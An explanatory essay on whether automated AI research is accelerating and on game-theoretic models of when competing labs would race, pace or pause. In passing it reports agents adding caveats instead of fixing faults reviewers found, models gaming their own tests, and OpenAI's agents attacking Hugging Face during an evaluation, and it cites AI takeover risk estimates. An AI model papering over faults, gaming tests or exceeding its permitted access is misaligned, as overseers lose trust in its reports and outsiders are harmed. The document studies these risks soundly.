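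### How much research OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete tasks without help. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

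The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write the code that serves models to users. By the formula above, the kind of work agents do worst will increasingly limit the overall speed of research.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. They credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.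 Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. These are recollections from a small group, but they concern coming up with ideas, which sceptics expect to be the last part of the job to be automated.

So far, agents' effort has grown much faster than the results. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents' working time rose elevenfold in about five months, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. The comparison is biased against the agents, because much of the period came before they were in heavy use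 and research takes months to reach a finished model. If gains on the index have still not sped up by the middle of 2027, that will be much stronger evidence of a bottleneck.

### The break in the pretraining curve

Pretraining loss shows the steepest acceleration on record. It is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI wants to use for its limits. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so OpenAI now reduces loss as much in one year as it used to in about seven.

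Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* he recalls that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results one after another. He also points to deep learning's history of simple insights that people missed for years. He admits that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can check a proof without waiting for a training run, so the comparison may overstate how quickly the advances would come.

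But Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. Consistent with this, a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the curve would flatten again when the backlog ran out. Mowshowitz raises further doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting for example that OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments, which could distort the comparison with the oldest models.

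Loss also leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. On 5 December METR offered a hypothesis for why loss might break from its old trend when capability indices do not. Models may differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until somebody tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should not be read as a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

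### Can models decide what to try?

Much of the disagreement is about research taste, the ability to see which experiments are worth running. Better taste also eases the limit set by chips, because a researcher who chooses experiments well can run fewer. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers think agents still lack this taste and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before scaling up. But a colleague had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

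In July, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of judgement with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days, paid computing power and $3,000 for the model's own use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6.

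The agents could read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they tried promising directions on poor or synthetic data and quickly dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When other AI tools reviewed their work and found real faults, the agents added caveats instead of fixing it. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent.

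Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer one of the best models.

According to the same essay, agents have made more progress on benchmarks where success is easy to verify. A laboratory could therefore automate research whose results are easy to verify long before it had an agent that noticed, after three days, that a question needed a different approach.

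### The brakes that Lambert and Reed describe

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Tülu 3, argued on engineering grounds in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that progress would be slower than in *AI 2027*. That 2025 scenario, by Kokotajlo and others, has automation multiplying the speed of AI research many times over. Lambert described real research as messy, with people looking through data, building intuitions and launching training runs on a hunch. He thought models were good at improving a narrow signal such as a benchmark score, but that such work would not have led anyone to try GPT-3. He also doubted that a company short of chips would let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of them.

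Lambert expected a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration, and he thought progress followed computing power too closely for a loop to sustain itself. METR has since measured an acceleration that faster growth in training compute does not explain, though the two rejected papers support his point about judgement. A commenter on the essay replied that the scenario never assumed coding would be enough. In the scenario, people working without AI help would need about five years to get from AI that codes better than anyone to AI that does all of AI research, including the parts that involve messy data. The coding AI makes research five times as fast, which cuts this to about one year. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large these numbers are.

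Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, grants that AI research might become fully automatic and denies that general superintelligence would soon follow. His argument goes like this:

1. Nobody, human or AI, gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data for practising most kinds of work. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice.
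3. Learning more efficiently from data does not help when there is none.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap, because nobody inside a data centre can check whether a simulated negotiation or election resembles a real one.
5. So the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

A laboratory that tried to skip the last step would optimize its models for its own tests, and their scores would rise without a matching gain in ability. Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people target it. He notes that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark.

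The weak point is the third step. People manage in unfamiliar jobs because they learn as they go, and automated researchers might find a way for models to do the same. Reed replies that automated researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. That seems right for politics or drug development, where feedback is slow. It's less convincing for fields where a computer can check the answer, such as cybersecurity and AI research itself, which carry some of the worst dangers. Even if Reed's argument is entirely correct, a laboratory could still end up with AI systems that have superhuman hacking ability.

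If he is right, the race would not end either. Companies would compete for customers and for the data their customers produce, and a company that withdrew its models from the market would fall behind for lack of practice.

### Why a plateau might be neither safe nor lasting

AI can still improve a great deal despite diminishing returns. With *r* at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in total research effort, or about ten doublings, yields five doublings of software efficiency, so the same chips would do 32 times as much. Capability might then level off far above where it is today, and AI at that level would not necessarily be safe. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become superhuman at most things either way.

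A plateau would also let other developers catch up, because the leaders would no longer be pulling ahead and better software would make it cheaper to reach the same level. More companies and governments would then have dangerous models, including some with weaker safeguards. The leading laboratories would have less reason to fear being overtaken by a better model, but would still compete on price and on how much they let their models do unsupervised.

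According to Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's loss data, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The race continued as laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length, and capability kept rising. Then pretraining began to improve again, faster than ever. The flat curve was therefore not a reliable sign that progress had stopped.

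Text has some randomness that no model can predict, so a model's loss can't fall below a certain floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach that floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in ability. A regulator who tracked only loss might see a plateau just as models were improving fastest.

### What to measure over the next year

Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would give the most informative single result. If the loop sustains itself, Anthropic's rate of improvement should rise well above double its earlier level without faster growth in computing power. If AI has only taken over the work it is good at, the rate should stay near double however many hours the agents work. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to automating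 it fully by the end of that year. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. If that share is still below 50 per cent next autumn, it would count heavily against Todd's forecast.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish this share, along with how well people oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Data on computing power would also test a prediction by Lambert, who argued that if research sped itself up, companies would put their chips into research before serving customers. A rising share of computing power for customers would therefore suggest that companies don't see this happening. Rules or agreements that capped research computing would invalidate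 the test.

Shadow evaluations would be a better test of AI agents' judgement if researchers ran them with current models on dozens of papers and did not tell reviewers which papers came from an AI. If agents began to abandon bad ideas and find better ones, sceptics would lose their strongest evidence.

A laboratory could also run an experiment that outsiders cannot, giving some teams twice as many agents and others twice as much computing power for experiments, then comparing how much each group improved its models. If extra agents helped little without extra chips, computing power would be the limit, and a rule on chips would slow research more reliably than a rule on which models may take part in it. Regulators could use the result only if the company published it, and Anthropic has already withheld most of the comparable evidence, saying it would help competitors.

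## When would competing firms stop? What the formal models show

AI may keep improving for years before any technical limit slows it. Until then, the laboratories will stop only if they choose to or a government makes them. Economists have studied when a company would benefit from stopping, mostly with formal models in which each company pursues its own profit. These models are too simple to predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but they show which facts matter most to that decision.

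### Two payoff tables

In a simple model, two laboratories must each decide whether to race or stop. If both stop, they earn 10 each. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 6. If both race, neither gets ahead and they earn 10 each. But any racing, by one laboratory or both, brings a chance of a disaster that would leave both with nothing. The tables show what a laboratory can expect to earn at two levels of this risk.

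| Racing carries a 10% risk | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory races | 9 | 12.6 |
| Laboratory stops | 5.4 | 10 |

| Racing carries a 40% risk | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory races | 6 | 8.4 |
| Laboratory stops | 3.6 | 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the laboratories face the prisoner's dilemma that Martin described. Both race and end up with 9 each, when they could have had 10 each by stopping. At 40 per cent, they are in an assurance game, since a laboratory whose rival stops earns 10 by stopping too and only 8.4 by racing. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk passes about 29 per cent.

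The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would race even if it could see that its rival had stopped, so only a penalty or a binding rule would stop it. In the assurance game, good monitoring might be enough. The argument that no laboratory can stop at any level of capability requires a prisoner's dilemma at every level, which is unlikely if the danger keeps growing with capability. But laboratories might still race in the assurance game. If its rival races, more danger reduces a laboratory's payoffs from racing and from stopping in the same proportion, so racing remains the better choice however high the danger goes.

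*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which only the order of the payoffs matters, and then disputes that case. One objection is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, whereas in the table the opponent's choice is fixed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the idea that "they" will build it if "we" don't, and includes sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

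Chief executives' statements are little help in telling whether the laboratories are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer to go more slowly if everyone else did. They may have been telling the truth, as they could be in an assurance game, but executives in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, because a company that means to race does best when its rivals stop.

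### Cutting corners to win

Most of this work starts from a model in which nobody can stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

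A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and so runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

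The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. On this scale, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as it could from the largest possible lead in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's capability | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

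More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Publishing capability scores could therefore raise the risk, and the three laboratories are now close enough for this concern to apply. It applies less to evaluators' reports on how careful each company is.

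*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by teams to give away part of their profits if they win. If the teams in the example above pledge half, to causes they value as highly as their own success, losing is half as bad. Enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Google's large stake in Anthropic should work similarly because Google would share in Anthropic's success, though the stake gives Anthropic no share in Google's.

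*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

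In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make a disaster less likely, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A cap on all of a laboratory's computing power could therefore make a three-company race slower but more dangerous. The AI Futures Project's version of a cap at least partly avoids this problem by reserving a share of computing power for safety research.

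Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. This gives companies a selfish reason, unrelated to keeping out start-ups, to ask for regulation. A common rule would relieve each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### How far two firms would go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is pushing the frontier forward, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

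A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing all of them. It therefore continues for as long as the proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. This rule sets two limits on the frontier:

- The upper limit is the level at which the gain equals the hazard rate for two firms that are neck and neck. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too, because going on alone would no longer pay.
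- The lower limit is the level at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival had never left the starting line. No firm stops the frontier short of this, since even without competition it would pay to go on.

Suppose, for example, that the firms compete for a fixed pool of profit. A firm at level *a* whose rival is at level *b* gets the share e^(0.2*a*)/(e^(0.2*a*) + e^(0.2*b*)), and the hazard rate is 0.01 times the frontier level. The proportional gain from advancing is then 0.2 times the rival's share. For two firms at the same level, this gain is 0.1, which equals the hazard rate at level 10. For a monopolist, it is 0.2/(e^(0.2*a*) + 1), which equals the hazard rate at about level 5.2. So the frontier stops between about 5.2 and 10.

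This contradicts the claim that a company acting without an agreement never benefits from stopping. But the stopping point is hardly safe. By the time the frontier reaches level *a*, the chance that a disaster has happened is 1 − e^(−0.005*a*²), or about 13 per cent at level 5.2 and 39 per cent at level 10. Two firms that reach level 10 together would have been better off never starting, since they have taken this risk and each still has half of a fixed pool.

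If market share were twice as sensitive to a lead (0.4 instead of 0.2), the upper limit would double to 20, and the chance of a disaster on the way there would be 86 per cent. If the hazard rate doubled instead, the upper limit would fall to 5 and the chance of a disaster to 22 per cent. Firms that knew about the greater danger would stop so much earlier that they would run less risk in total.

### Slow news and distrust

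A firm that stops at the upper limit relies on its rival to notice that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens when the rival notices only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to the rival, which is still advancing, and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates.

In the numerical example, racing would bring a disaster after one period on average, and both firms would stop at once if they could see each other's actions. If news of a rival's actions takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone) in which both race until disaster strikes. They might still stop, but nothing ensures that they will. With faster news they always stop eventually, but each waits for the other to go first, so they stop later than they would if they could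 see each other. This extra time shrinks as the delay does. In this example, only a very long delay makes racing until disaster an equilibrium, as long as each firm is sure that its rival is rational.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, they could stop together on an agreed date, but neither would stop first, so they might also race forever. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows.

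Faster detection can make an agreement to stop less likely to hold before it makes it more likely. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. If detection is slow, a firm that secretly continues must run a dangerous race for a long time before it learns whether its rival stopped, which gives it a reason to stop on time. If detection is faster, a firm can wait for confirmation with little added danger, so both wait and neither stops. Only when detection is faster still is a firm better off stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

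In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can agree to stop if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 periods, they can only race. If it takes less than 0.56 periods, stopping becomes possible again, and with instant news the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 30 per cent.

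In their formulas, the reversal occurs only under deep distrust, when that chance is between about 7 and 12 per cent. But the danger in the example is also extreme, and companies that face a milder one need much more confidence in one another. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, and news took four periods on average, the minimum trust needed for an agreed stop would rise from 7 to about 35 per cent.

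In this model, trust concerns whether a rival would ever stop, not whether it tells the truth. An honest laboratory would never stop if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary. The public agreement among Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk in September is therefore slightly more valuable than it looks, because although it committed no one to stopping, it made it harder to believe that any of them dismissed the danger entirely.

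### Keeping up with safety research

In September Fudenberg and Koh published the second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which is closer to what the laboratories now propose. Firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed below the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so a pause does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up. In this model, pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

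Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard rate from racing is lower than this, the firms find the extra growth worth the danger, and lasting pacing is impossible.

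A firm gains more from racing when its rival is also racing, because slowing down would sacrifice its own growth without sparing it the effects of its rival's. That gain is (1 − *g*)α, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard rate exceeds it. If the hazard rate is between this gain and the smaller gain from racing against a rival that is pacing, both racing and pacing can last. If the hazard rate varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

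The values in the table are calculated with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The last column shows how long firms could hide their progress without making pacing collapse, assuming a discount rate of 3. The periods are arbitrary and do not correspond to months or years.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | What can last if progress is visible | Longest concealment that still allows pacing |
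|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.7 | Racing or pacing | 0.20 periods |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 periods |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | No limit |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard rate of 0.9. When two firms start level at the safety threshold, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both pace, about 16 per cent more than the 0.345 each gets if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the beginning, so both firms could strongly prefer a mutual slowdown and still refuse to start one.

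In the middle region, a simple threat can keep firms pacing. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either starts racing. Concealment weakens the threat because a firm can build up a lead before its rival knows it is racing. Fudenberg and Koh represent concealment as a delay between developing a model and deploying it, when its capabilities become public. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as METR, could shorten or remove the delay by reporting on models inside the company.

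This creates a problem for a company that holds back a finished model for safety reasons, as Anthropic has done. Customers are safer for a while, but rivals must guess what the company has, and a long enough delay could make pacing collapse. A laboratory that delays releases therefore has a greater need for evaluators its competitors trust. The formal model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

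Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain and reduces the growth firms give up by pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard rate of 0.7 would be enough to rule out permanent racing. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would give up too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up. This happens even under strategies that would have led to pacing if capability had started closer to the threshold.

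The firms also might not choose the safest form of cooperation. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which firms take turns advancing into dangerous territory, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An agreement that companies design for their own benefit could therefore expose the public to more risk than a rule that keeps every firm at the safety threshold.

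### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, the disaster costs both players *D*. In the simplest case, the winner takes everything, which gives these expected payoffs:

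- The player that deploys first gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The player that comes second gets −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected cost of the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however terrible the disaster would be. If *I* is 1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 20, a player would rather be first when AGI is worth more than 1.25, but expects to lose by deploying if AGI is worth less than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Raising *D* to 100 moves the upper end of the range to 26.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged.

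A greater danger makes firms stop earlier in *Racing to Ruin* but has no effect on deployment in Tan's model, because the two models make different assumptions about the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop. In Tan's, the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, so waiting never prevents a disaster. The "rival races" column of the payoff tables shows this case. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if misalignment would do enough harm.

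Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If AGI is worth 3 in the example, the first player gets −2.6 and the second −4, so being first is better than being second. But if both waited, each would get 0, and neither would gain by deploying alone. The players in the suicide region are therefore in an assurance game, and Tan's conclusion follows only if each is convinced that the other will deploy.

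His model adds most when a player thinks itself more careful than its rival. With the same costs, suppose a laboratory puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75. It then believes that going first reduces the expected cost of disaster by 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is enough to cover the whole investment, so it would rather be first even if AGI had no commercial value. A larger *D* strengthens this motive, so the people who fear a disaster most may have the most reason to hurry. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic in much the same terms.

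Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for developers to post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. He finds that the collateral would have to be 2*D*, twice the cost of global ruin, and concedes that nobody could post that much. The second is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be about 44 per cent, far more than any laboratory has offered its competitors. Less collateral or a smaller share would still help.

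He is also wary of transparency near the end of a race. If monitoring shows that a rival is years behind, the leader can relax and work on safety, but if it shows that a rival is about to finish, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so good monitoring would seldom show any of them a lead long enough to let it relax.

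### How well the assumptions fit the laboratories

All these results depend on simplifications, and some matter more than others.

Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* also exists with more firms, but competition changes its level. With three equal firms in the illustration above, each has two-thirds of the market left to win, so the limit rises from 10 to about 13.3 and the chance of disaster before reaching it rises from 39 to 59 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) suggests that firms in large, uneven industries may behave more safely. In its simulations, unsafe development was less common when a few firms had many more connections than the rest than when every firm competed with every other. The three leading laboratories all compete with one another, so this result gives little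 reason to expect safer behaviour from them.

Every firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models knows the hazard rate. Real laboratories have to guess it, and the least worried laboratory has the most influence on where the frontier stops. Suppose one firm in the illustration believes the hazard rate is half as high as the other thinks. If the more worried firm stopped at level 10, its rival would continue alone to about 13.4. Shared evidence about danger could therefore matter as much as evidence about who has stopped.

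*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when firms stop. This is its least realistic assumption, because dangerous models still exist after training stops. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version in which the danger remains. Stopping then protects a firm only from any further increase, so the firm compares its proportional gain from continuing with the growth of the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. At level 10 in the illustration, with a discount rate of 0.1, this ratio is 0.01/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.05. The gain is still 0.1, so the firm continues. The ratio falls further as the hazard rate rises, because a firm that already expects disaster has little left to protect.

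In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. If it could, the threat of resuming could make firms stop short of the upper limit or keep racing beyond it. Fudenberg and Koh are still studying both possibilities. Almost any real pause would be reversible, since a company can restart a paused project at any time, and Anthropic's training delay has a planned end. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is therefore the better guide.

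The models assume that firms care only about profit. Leaders who also care about the public should stop earlier than the models predict, because they consider harm that the company doesn't pay for. But if they think their rivals are careless, that concern can make them race, as in Tan's example. Concern for the public makes a laboratory safer only if its leaders also have some trust in the other laboratories.

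### Which region the laboratories are in

Fudenberg and Koh's second model has only a few parameters, so one can try rough values. Suppose that a year of racing would double a laboratory's profits if its rivals stood still, that a year of racing by its rivals would cut those profits by about 40 per cent, and that safety research advances half as fast as capability could. Then α is about 0.7, β about 0.5 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing becomes possible when the risk from racing reaches roughly 10 per cent a year, and racing stops being an equilibrium at roughly 30 per cent.

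Well-informed people disagree enough about the risk to put the laboratories at opposite ends of this scale. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, somewhat above 10 per cent within a decade, is little more than 1 per cent a year when spread evenly. At that level, companies that cared only about profit would race. The AI Futures Project's worked example, a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover during eighteen months at full speed, is about 60 per cent a year. At that level, the same companies should pace. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and spreading the risk evenly probably understates the danger in the years when models are most capable. A laboratory could therefore have a profit motive to race at first and lose it as its models improve.

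Conduct would be better evidence than forecasts.

| Region | What a laboratory would do | Facts that would place it there |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Race even after evaluators confirm that its rivals have slowed | A small lead is very profitable, and its own staff put the yearly danger low |
| Racing or pacing | Slow down when its rivals do, and speed up if one of them departs | The danger is serious, but customers and researchers quickly leave a company that falls behind |
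| Pacing only | Slow down for a long time while its rivals race | Its own staff put the yearly danger very high, or safety research nearly keeps up with capability |

No laboratory has yet made a verified stop, so nobody has seen how a rival would respond to one. Anthropic's six-week training delay is too short to place the company in the bottom row. Pachocki has promised that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, which would be much stronger evidence if the company did so while its competitors continued.

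The most useful figures are how much revenue each company loses for every month it is behind, and how much danger its own safety team thinks another year at full speed would add. The companies already have these figures or could estimate them. Embedded evaluators could collect both, and might find that the laboratories are not all in the same region of the model.

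## What would a slowdown buy, and how much can one company achieve?

How much safer a slowdown would make the world is a separate question from when firms would slow down. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). He starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which three companies at full speed complete the takeoff, from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts, in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. He then asks how slowly the companies would go under a common rule that limits every competitor's speed at once, and how much the rule would reduce the danger.

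The timeline begins only when AI can automate all coding. In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for this between 2027 and 2030.

### How Gan's model works

The model has five parts:

1. **Computing power.** Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it puts 50 per cent into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.
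2. **Capability.** Quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace of progress. Better models also help with research, which becomes ten times as productive by the end. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only about 3.
3. **Safety knowledge.** It grows at a steady rate while safety research continues, even during a pause in capability research. A year of learning removes about 64 per cent of the danger at every later level.
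4. **Hazard.** Some danger comes from having models of a given capability in use, and some from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Each source supplies half of the danger at full speed. Gan places three-quarters of the total in the second half of the capability scale, so most of it falls in the last three months of a race.
5. **The prize.** A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. With a one-year lead over two level rivals, its chance is 55 per cent instead of a third. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all three with nothing.

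The hazard rate is (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*), where *h* is the danger of the models in use, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the danger per unit of progress and *S* is safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month. A slower laboratory has a larger *S* when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to *h*. If safety research added nothing to *S*, a slowdown would only lengthen this exposure and make a catastrophe more likely.

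### Why halving research adds only four months

Suppose all three laboratories cut their research share from 50 to 25 per cent. One might expect the takeoff to last twice as long, but in Gan's model it lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. For a research share *x*, the length *T* in months comes from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

With *x* at 0.25, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 to the power 1.842. Multiplying 1.842 by 12 gives 22.1.

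Halving the computing power slows research by only 29 per cent, because research speed scales with the square root of computing power. That alone would stretch the takeoff to about 25.5 months. But new chips keep arriving, so a slower laboratory has more of them by the time it reaches the later stages, which cuts more than three months from that figure.

Most of the extra time also comes early. By Gan's formulas, 3.7 of the 4.1 added months fall in the first half of the capability scale, while the second half lengthens only from 2.9 to 3.3 months. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of constant caps on research computing. The early months still help somewhat, because what people learn in them makes later models safer. Halving the research share lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 66 per cent.

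How much a cap slows research depends on how much computing power researchers need to find better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power went into developing each one. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. If he is right, Gan's square root may overstate the effect of a cap.

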